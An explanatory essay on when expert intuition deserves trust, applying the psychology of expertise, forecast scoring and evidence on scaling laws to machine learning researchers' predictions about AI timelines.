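# When machine learning researchers' intuition can be trusted: training runs, feedback and forecasts over years

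## When expert intuition can be trusted

Expert intuition is an immediate judgment that comes from recognising a pattern learned through experience, without explicit analysis. Psychologists have studied it in chess masters, firefighters, nurses, stockbrokers and political analysts, and have found real skill in some of these groups and almost none in others. Machine learning researchers, who design and train AI systems, rely on intuition when they choose which experiment to run and guess how it will turn out. Survey organisers and policymakers also ask them what AI will be able to do in five, ten or twenty years, and when it will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely the ability to do nearly all intellectual work as well as people do. It is not obvious that practice with experiments helps researchers answer these questions.

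### The dispute over technical familiarity

Superforecasters are generalists who earned the name through their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved soon. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) reports that the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, against 3% among the domain experts, and that months of discussion barely changed either group's estimate. One explanation is that the superforecasters did not know the technology. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and worried about AI more than most, wrote that many of his colleagues suspected hype and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.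 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers advice organisation, lists a lack of AI expertise among the superforecasters' weaknesses and adds that events had already falsified their predictions about how much computation developers would use for training.

The accusation matters only if technical familiarity improves judgment about the years ahead. 80,000 Hours also doubts this, pointing out in its review that someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm and still be poor at thinking about trends across the field. The 2022 tournament cannot settle the question, partly because McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*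 later found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters also don't always give later dates than experts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, and the experts' was 2050.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* draws on the same tournament but acknowledges that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical domains such as AI or to long-range forecasts. Superforecasters therefore have a forecasting record on other subjects, while the experts have technical experience that may or may not help them forecast. Psychologists have a general method for judging whether such experience makes intuition reliable.

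### Intuition as recognition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Klein had spent much of his career on naturalistic decision making, which studies skilled people at work in the field. Kahneman came from research on heuristics and biases, which uses experiments to expose mental shortcuts and the errors they cause. They expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on most. Their article reviews and interprets earlier research and contains no new experiment, but an admirer of intuition and a sceptic agreed on the conditions for trusting it, which is some reason to take those conditions seriously.

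They start from a definition by Herbert Simon, who had studied chess players. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. In Simon's words, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight, which take strong players about a decade of serious play to learn. On this view, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing in principle what a small child does when recognising a dog.

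Klein studied such recognition under pressure in commanders of firefighting companies. He and his colleagues found that the commanders usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. If they found a flaw, they tried to fix it, and they turned to the next most plausible option only if they couldn't. They had learned from more than a decade of real and imagined fires how flames spread through a building and which signs precede a collapse.

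Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a set of cues. Some of these were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. An expert's inability to explain a hunch is therefore weak evidence against it. But the hunch can be trusted only if there are real cues behind it, and an outsider can look for them.

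### Valid cues and good feedback

If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only where there is something to recognise and the person has had a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein therefore set two conditions. The first is that the environment has high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues an observer could identify and either later events or the outcomes of possible actions. The second is that the expert has had prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler add in their handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, that experience can supply accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable, so an unpredictable environment also makes practice less useful.

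Picking individual stocks fails on validity. If public information could predict how a stock will do, buyers and sellers would already have moved the price to reflect it. Traders get plenty of practice and daily feedback from prices, but neither helps, because last year's patterns don't carry over to this year.

Expert intuition also fails at long-range political forecasting, but the reason is less certain. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later co-authored the 2022 tournament, collected long-term forecasts from highly educated, experienced political experts. After about fifteen years, it was clear that they had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao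 had been female. This thought experiment is persuasive about particular events, but a forecaster who waits ten years for each answer also gets almost no practice, and could fail even where usable regularities exist. We therefore can't tell from the failures alone whether the experts lacked regularities to learn or enough practice to learn them. The difference matters greatly to forecasters because weak regularities that defeat intuition can sometimes support a formula that does better than chance.

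Kahneman and Klein mention a clearer example of experts who have not learned a regular environment, which is firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The fire obeys the same physics as any other, but the commanders have never dealt with one under these conditions.

A field can have high validity and still be very uncertain. A good poker player can't know the next card and loses many hands, but the odds are stable, so players get better at spotting favourable bets with practice. Frequent expert errors alone therefore don't show that a field is unlearnable. Even if half of all experiments fail, a researcher could have real skill at choosing them if something visible beforehand distinguishes the more promising ones.

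Feedback can also be quick and frequent but false. The psychologist Robin Hogarth uses the term "wicked environment" for a setting where misleading feedback teaches people wrong intuitions. He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. The patients he suspected fell ill because he had infected them. His record of correct predictions was superb, but it did not test his intuition because the outcomes depended on his predictions.

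Kahneman and Klein hold that sufficiently talented people will eventually develop skill wherever the cues are valid and the feedback is good. Their own example of baseball scouts suggests some caution about this claim. The scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but they neglected important variables and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. It seems safer to treat valid cues and good feedback as necessary conditions and to ask for a record of performance as well. Larrick and Feiler include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise, while noting that other scholars rely on nominations by peers. Credentials and reputation can identify a respected machine learning researcher without showing that the researcher forecasts well.

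### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein find no subjective marker that lets experts tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one. Confidence depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, and much less on its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can produce a very firm belief. In a later interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that people who can construct a simple and coherent story will feel confident regardless of how well it is grounded in reality.

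As a young man in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do in training and combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments had negligible validity. He still felt the same confidence after seeing the statistics, and later named this feeling the illusion of validity.

Even where no skill exists, an answer often comes to mind because people unknowingly answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. Kahneman and Klein describe a student named Julie, a graduating senior who read fluently at the age of four, and ask for a guess at her grade average. Most people immediately think of an average about as impressive as her early reading. They have judged how precocious she was and converted that judgment into a grade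 average. The correlation between early reading and later grades is weak, so the best guess is much closer to the mean. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.3 and that Julie's reading was two standard deviations above the mean. If the relationship is linear, the best prediction for her grades is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The intuitive answer is about two standard deviations above the mean, and people don't notice that they have answered a different question.

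Technical training gives limited protection against faulty intuition. In the first study of the heuristics and biases tradition, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked sophisticated methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would choose in realistic research situations. The respondents chose poorly when they followed intuition, although they knew the rules that would have corrected their choices. The advice to researchers was to compute the sample size instead of relying on intuition.

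### Skill in one task and none in the next

By the early 1990s, researchers studying judgment had found experts' decisions flawed, while cognitive scientists had found experts competent. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed part of this disagreement to the judgment researchers' focus on fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and the cognitive scientists' focus on static fields such as physics. He proposed that expert performance depends partly on the characteristics of the task, as well as on the expert's knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies.

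Kahneman and Klein report two lists of professions from a review by Shanteau. He found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The professions with good records tended to have predictable outcomes, much experience and good feedback, and they tended to deal with things that don't change while the expert examines them. Intelligence and years of study do not obviously separate the lists, since psychiatrists, for example, also train for a long time.

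Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, which means having real skill at some of a profession's tasks and none at others, and finding it hard to tell which are which. They believe most expertise is like this. Auditors who are reliable on hard data such as accounts receivable may do much worse with signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced, even though both judgments draw on the same knowledge.

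Kahneman attributes the resulting overconfidence to the difference between short-term and long-term feedback. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often receive ample feedback on their short-term tasks, which gives them good reason to feel competent. They carry this confidence over to their long-term judgments, where feedback is sparse, ambiguous and too late to correct it. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, whom Klein had studied, seem less prone to this overconfidence. They typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, and Klein and Kahneman connect this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

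In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman said he would trust intuition less than Klein would when a problem is unique or nearly so. Klein was willing to listen to experienced executives even where validity is only moderate, provided they treat the gut feeling as one data point and then evaluate it deliberately. On Klein's view, a researcher's hunch about the next decade might be worth hearing, but it would need to be examined before anyone adopted it.

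### Two ways for a forecast to be good

We can tell whether experience has produced skill only by scoring people's judgments. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A person can be good at either one without being good at the other.

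Imagine ten experiments, five of which turn out to succeed, and three researchers who each state a probability of success for every experiment beforehand.

| Researcher | Forecasts for the five successes | Forecasts for the five failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all five | 50% for all five | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for four, 20% for one | 80% for one, 20% for four | 0.16 |
| C | 40% for all five | 10% for all five | 0.185 |

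The Brier score in the last column is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Researcher B misses by 0.2 on eight forecasts and by 0.8 on two. The squared misses are 0.04 and 0.64, so the total is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.60, and the average over the ten forecasts is 0.16.

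Researcher A has perfect calibration, since half of the events that received 50% happened, but no discrimination. Researcher C has perfect discrimination, with every success rated above every failure, but poor calibration, because events that received 40% happened every time. Researcher B does fairly well on both and gets the best score. Grouping the forecasts by stated probability separates the two components. Calibration error is then the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency within its group, and discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall frequency of 50%. The Brier score equals 0.25 (the score for saying 50% every time), plus calibration error, minus discrimination. This gives 0.25 + 0.185 − 0.25 = 0.185 for C and 0.25 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.16 for B.

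C's forecasts are easier to correct than A's. Someone who had seen C's record could learn to read her 40% as near certainty, provided the pattern held on new questions. A's forecasts contain no information that an adjustment could recover. A researcher who can tell which methods work but expects too little from all of them would resemble C, and a single average score would not separate the skill from the bias.

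Ten forecasts are far too few to assess a forecaster, and scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* observes that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. A score is therefore informative mainly in comparison with other forecasters' scores. When forecasters answer different questions, the scorer has to correct for difficulty. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, makes this correction, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the concern that each layer of statistical correction adds uncertainty.

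### What a machine learning researcher practises

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run fits these parameters to data. At each step, a program measures the model's error as a single number, the loss, and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that should reduce it. In the basic training of a language model, the loss is high when the model has given low probability to the word that actually came next in the text. The researcher chooses the hyperparameters, which are settings that the fitting process does not learn, such as the size of each adjustment (the learning rate) or the number of layers in the model. To test a change, such as a new mixture of data or a different learning rate, the researcher typically tries it in a small run, watches the loss curve, and compares the result with a run without the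 change. Researchers also test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems that appears in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

Machine learning researchers constantly make local judgments, which are predictions about experiments or methods whose results arrive within hours to months. They might predict that a learning rate is high enough to make the loss spike, or that a new method will beat the old one on a benchmark. A trajectory judgment is a prediction about what AI systems in general will be able to do several years ahead, for example that they will complete month-long software projects without help by 2032. The same researcher may make both kinds of judgment in one conversation, using the same vocabulary and sounding equally confident. Some predictions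 fall in between, such as the best score any laboratory will reach on a particular benchmark by the end of next year. The result arrives fairly soon and is a number the researcher knows well, but it also depends on the plans, budgets and discoveries of other laboratories.

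## The argument against researchers' intuition about AI timelines

AI timelines are predictions of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually one comparable to a human's. They are trajectory judgments, and people have published them since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) argued that the psychology of expertise gives strong reasons not to trust experts' timelines, and reported that a database of 95 predictions confirmed this. The argument still deserves an answer, but the confirmation rested on a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala later agreed.

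### Shanteau's table applied to AI

James Shanteau compared professions and listed ten task properties that go with good or poor performance by experts. The table below applies each property to predicting a date for human-level AI.

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly | Predicting a date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | Changing, since methods and budgets shift before the date arrives |
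| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Unclear |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree on the stimuli | They disagree about which facts matter |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Less predictable if AI requires new ideas |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Some errors expected |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Unique |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Almost none |
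| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Mostly subjective |
| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | Decomposable, though many forecasters don't try |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Rare |

Armstrong and Sotala discuss only some of these rows. They consider tolerance of error the one clearly favourable property and leave open whether human-level AI counts as a thing or as behaviour. They put the most weight on feedback. Human-level AI had never existed, so most experts who predicted its date had never learned whether they were right and were relying on untested impressions.

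Several of the rows overlap, so they aren't all separate reasons to doubt the experts. For example, a task that happens only once can't provide repeated feedback, so uniqueness and missing feedback are nearly the same fact.

How predictable AI timelines are depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is work on a problem that effort and money will solve, from insight, which is an idea nobody has had yet. People estimate grind fairly well. Project managers can often judge how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come, even for people who are very good at having them. Luke Muehlhauser gives an example in *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. In the early 1920s, the mathematician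 David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that √2^√2 is transcendental. The proof that Hilbert expected last came within a few years. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

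An individual expert can do better than the table suggests by breaking the problem into parts, building a model, or practising on related tasks that do give feedback. Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly few forecasters did any of this. One of their examples of a date based purely on feeling is 2207, which Armstrong himself predicted in 2007. He says in *ai timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by it.

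Muehlhauser accepted the argument in his essay, citing the changing stimuli and the lack of feedback, but he also reported a survey that the experts seem to have got right. In that survey, published in 1973, Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Their most common answer was more than 50 years. Few people would say that computers had reached that level by 2023, so the answer was correct. But it was also very easy to get right, because "more than 50 years" covers everything from several decades to thousands of years.

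### The misread column

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the database for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions they took to be from experts with the 33 they took to be from non-experts. Among the supposed experts, 21 predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) among the supposed non-experts. The two distributions looked almost identical, which suggested that both groups chose their dates in a similar way. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the claim and added that, leaving out dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts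 and 27 for non-experts.

This comparison could not have measured accuracy even with the right labels. Two groups can make similar predictions overall even if one is more accurate, and Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that the experts might be more accurate.

However, the labels were wrong. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have columns for how the forecaster had reached the prediction, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that someone must have misread the column, and Armstrong and Sotala both accepted that the finding depended on this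 error.

"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave their own intuition without further justification and non-experts who relied on what experts thought, so an expert who used a model or an argument went into the other group. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because the database contained more than one prediction from each. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was counted as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, a journalist, was counted as an expert. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, so the column was related to expertise, but she did not think the relationship was close enough for the result to hold.

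The paper accidentally compared predictions that rested on expert authority with predictions that mostly did not, and found little difference. Grace doubts this is much evidence that experts' intuitions and their models lead to the same dates, since Kurzweil, for example, gives about the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

AI Impacts later cleaned the data, removing duplicates and survey summaries and adding some missing predictions, for a total of 65. It also sorted the forecasters into four groups, which Armstrong then used in a replacement analysis. The first two columns below come from AI Impacts and the last two from Armstrong.

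| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date, since 2000 | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

People who worked on AI expected it much sooner than outsiders did, although the outsiders' median comes from only six predictions. The two groups of researchers also differ by 18 years, so technical training alone did not produce agreement on the date. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that such gaps could mean that one group has more information or that one is biased. If the people most optimistic about a field are the ones who enter it, its members will be too optimistic on average even when their individual errors are random. Public predictions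 may also overrepresent people with something exciting to say. In a rough comparison, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that surveys produced dates on the order of a decade later than public statements by similar people.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared 15 predictions whose dates had already passed with the whole set, a comparison that did not depend on the misread column. The two looked much alike, and they inferred that recent predictions probably contained the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2005, two of the ten-year predictions and one of the twenty-year predictions have failed, but none of the thirty-year predictions has, because there hasn't been time.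 Failed predictions should therefore look less far ahead, on average, than the rest even if forecasters never change their habits, and a close match between the two sets would suggest that habits had changed.

AI Impacts also directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, and they looked alike. This counts somewhat against the forecasters, since it may mean they were ignoring decades of developments in the field. But a person can also reasonably continue to think AI is about three decades away as the years go by.

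Even after all these corrections, the predictions still vary widely. Forecasters often disagreed by fifty years, so many of them must have been wrong, unless they had very different machines in mind. Muehlhauser made this point in a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and credited it to Grace. The review repeats the theoretical concern about expert performance but not the comparison of experts with non-experts, and it lists Grace's correction among its sources. Muehlhauser also thought the experts' predictions were somewhat informative, because the experts could have agreed that human-level AI was at least a century away but didn't. AI Impacts likewise guesses, in *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

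### The argument in four premises

Without the spreadsheet result, the case against researchers' intuition rests on theory. It can be put as follows:

1. Expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had enough practice with good feedback.
2. The abilities that AI will have several years from now do not depend on cues that anyone could learn to read today.
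3. Nobody has had enough feedback on predictions that far ahead.
4. Skill with training runs does not carry over to such predictions.

The conclusion is that a researcher's experience gives us no good reason to trust the researcher's intuition about AI several years ahead.

The conclusion doesn't require every premise. If there are no learnable cues, nobody can acquire the skill, however much feedback they get. If there are such cues, the conclusion follows only if researchers lack feedback and their existing skill doesn't carry over, because they might have learned the relevant cues from their experiments. Better records of past forecasts could eventually make up for a lack of feedback, but they would not help if there were nothing to learn.

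Armstrong and Sotala say much more about feedback than about whether skill carries over between tasks, though their advice that experts train on related tasks with better feedback assumes that some does. A defender of researchers' intuition could reply that training runs are exactly this kind of related task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a report on a large survey of researchers, similarly argues that familiarity with the technology and its past dynamics puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses, although it cautions that their expertise is in AI research.

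The 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, is one reason to be careful about trusting researchers' intuition on timelines. Its organisers included the designer of an early IBM computer and the founder of information theory, and they knew from experience what computers could do. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers saw these problems as similar to ones they were used to solving. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic from outside the field, turned out to be much closer to the truth, though anyone judging by credentials at the time should have trusted the organisers. One case can't show that technical skill never carries over to forecasting, but this one shows that skilled people can extrapolate badly from what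 they know and still seem reasonable.

### Whether the two conditions are necessary

The first premise comes from Kahneman and Klein, who call both conditions necessary. It is hard to deny as a claim about skill, but an unskilled intuition can also be right. Kahneman and Klein accept that judgments based on simple heuristics are often useful, and claim only that they deserve less trust than judgments rooted in specific experience. Someone who expects the next five years of AI to look like the last five may do quite well while progress is steady, but we would need a reason from outside that person's intuition to think it will stay steady.

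The conditions are also matters of degree. Recognising a dog takes far less practice than mastering chess, so the amount of feedback needed depends on the skill. Not all of it has to come from personal experience. Fire commanders learn partly by imagining fires and discussing them with colleagues. A researcher could similarly learn from what earlier researchers expected and what happened next, which makes it harder to say flatly that nobody has had enough feedback. But the commanders' imagined fires build on real ones they have watched from beginning to end, and a researcher imagining the arrival of human-level AI has no comparable experience to build on.

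The conditions are also not sufficient, as the example of the baseball scouts suggests. This doesn't weaken the argument, which uses them only as requirements. But a defender of researchers' intuition can't establish that researchers have learned from their experiments just by showing that they get quick and accurate feedback.

A more serious limitation is that the premise covers only intuition, and people can also predict by deliberate reasoning. Muehlhauser mentions that astronomers can predict eclipses decades or centuries in advance. They don't need feedback on a prediction for the year 2200, because the calculation uses laws that they have tested many times over shorter periods. Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus that expertise in decision making of any kind emerges only under specifiable conditions, so deliberate reasoning needs scrutiny too. But tests of the method can support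 it in place of the forecaster's practice at the whole task.

In 1989, David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. One correctly guessed 1997. Thirteen guessed a year from 1992 to 1995, one said never, and 28 guessed 1998 or later, including 11 who guessed 2010 or later. Chess programs had been improving at a regular pace for two decades, and forecasters who simply extrapolated got almost exactly the right year, but most of the participants failed to use that trend. Human-level AI is harder to forecast, because Muehlhauser knew of no measure that both improved predictably and would clearly signal its arrival.

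It can be hard to tell whether a forecast comes from deliberate reasoning. An expert may take the date when computers will reach a certain power from a hardware trend, but the claim that this much power is enough for human-level AI may still be a hunch. In conversation, Muehlhauser sometimes changed a person's mind about one part of the reasoning behind a timeline, but the person's overall estimate rarely moved. He suspected that the estimate did not come from the parts they had discussed, and admitted that the same might be true of his own. One way to check a researcher's claim to be using a model is to change an important input and see whether the predicted date changes too.

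### What the argument would leave open

Even if all four premises are true, a researcher who says that AI will do most office work within six years could still be right. The argument removes the researcher's experience as a reason to believe the prediction, but it doesn't give a reason to disbelieve it. Muehlhauser's essay goes further, quoting an earlier claim he made with Anna Salamon that a gut feeling about when AI will arrive is probably wrong. That claim is fair for an exact year, because there are so many years to choose from, but it doesn't follow for a broad prediction such as "within fifty years".

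The argument also doesn't favor late dates over early ones. A researcher who feels that human-level AI is a century away is relying on intuition just as much as one who feels that it is three years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should greatly increase their uncertainty about any predicted date. In 2013 Muehlhauser thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. In the 2016 review, his 70% interval ran from about 10 to 120 years.

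Finally, even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that anyone else's forecasts are better. If AI's future abilities have no learnable cues, superforecasters can't have learned them either, and they have no more feedback than researchers on events that haven't happened. If technical skill doesn't carry over to forecasting, researchers lose an apparent advantage, but that doesn't make them worse than others. Armstrong and Sotala stress that all their doubts about experts apply equally to non-experts, whose opinions we had no reason to trust in the first place. Generalists might still do better for some other reason, such as long practice in putting probabilities on events, but we would need evidence of that from their forecasting scores.

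## Which outcomes in machine learning are regular enough to learn

The second premise of the argument against researchers' intuition is that no cues anyone could learn to read today predict AI's abilities several years from now. This is hard to accept or reject as a whole, because a cue can be valid for one outcome and not for another. For example, the loss early in a training run may be a good guide to the loss at the end but a poor guide to whether the finished model can write a working program. Researchers can predict the loss of larger models fairly well, but particular abilities less well. Broad measures of AI ability have risen steadily, but their pace has changed enough to make forecasts over several years very uncertain.

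### Training loss

When developers enlarge a language model and train it on more data, its loss usually falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used form:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from training runs. The constant e is the irreducible loss. It would remain however large the model became, because even a perfect model could not always predict which of several reasonable words a writer would choose next.

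Training costs computation (compute) roughly in proportion to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. For the best choice, the formula reduces to one that depends only on compute, C, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains:

L(C) = e + k × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

If α and β are both 0.1, then γ is 0.01/0.2, or 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. If the loss was 2.0 and 1.5 of that was irreducible, it would fall to about 1.95. Halving the reducible part would take about a million times the compute. These gains are small for the money, but a researcher can know roughly how large they will be before spending it.

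Researchers described power laws relating error to data in the 1990s, and in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues refined the method in 2022 and got different results. Pearce and Song later traced discrepancies between the two studies to the use of small-scale experiments. A 2025 survey found that scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that those fitted to small models were unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments*, however, found that the laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, provided researchers tune each model rigorously, though it still advises care in extrapolating from them.

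The accuracy of a loss forecast also depends on the formula. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to small models and used them to predict how three larger ones, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, would do at predicting a passage's last word. A formula without the irreducible term predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the largest model. Since loss is logarithmic, the model gave the right words about 40% less probability than the formula implied. Adding the irreducible term cut the average error from 22% to 6%. On a second family of models, whose training data had fewer duplicates, the error fell only to 10%. The formula without the term is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a researcher who extended the line by eye would make the same mistake.

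A scaling law can also stop holding when something other than scale changes. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026), researchers added film genres to the training data of a small language model that recommends films. The model's results got worse and no longer followed a power law. The researchers suspected that the inputs, now about 30% longer, held more than such a small model could absorb, and they expected such failures to be rare. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) mentions "broken" scaling laws, which describe a change from one power law to another. Someone who has seen only the results before the break may have no way to predict it.

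Premise 2 is therefore false for training loss, at least while the method and data stay much the same. But people who ask about AI timelines want to know what the systems will be able to do, and loss is only an indirect guide to that.

### From loss to particular abilities

The loss is an average over all the text in a test set, and most of that text has little to do with any one ability. So two models with the same loss can differ at arithmetic if one was trained on more of it. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes evidence that the mix of training data strongly affects how performance on a task improves with scale.

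Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data to see whether the loss of small models predicts how larger ones will perform on tasks. Some earlier studies had found a linear relationship after transforming the scores, but in this reanalysis a linear trend fit closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment's setup could completely change the trend.

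The other 61% may still be predictable, since a different curve might fit them. *Capability Salience Vector* reports that Owen (2024) could predict performance on two broad benchmarks, BBH and MMLU, with an S-shaped curve, and that the errors shrank as he included more models. Both benchmarks combine many tasks, so sudden changes on single tasks may partly cancel out in the total. A researcher might then predict an overall score well without knowing which abilities a new model will have.

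Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and far better than chance beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples. If Wei and colleagues were right, a researcher could watch several generations of models fail at a task without any warning that the next would succeed.

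Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. For example, a model might get credit for a ten-word answer only if every word is right. If it gets each word right independently with probability p, it gets credit with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
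| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model that improves steadily on single words shows almost no progress at first and then a great deal. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced such all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, most of the curves became smooth.

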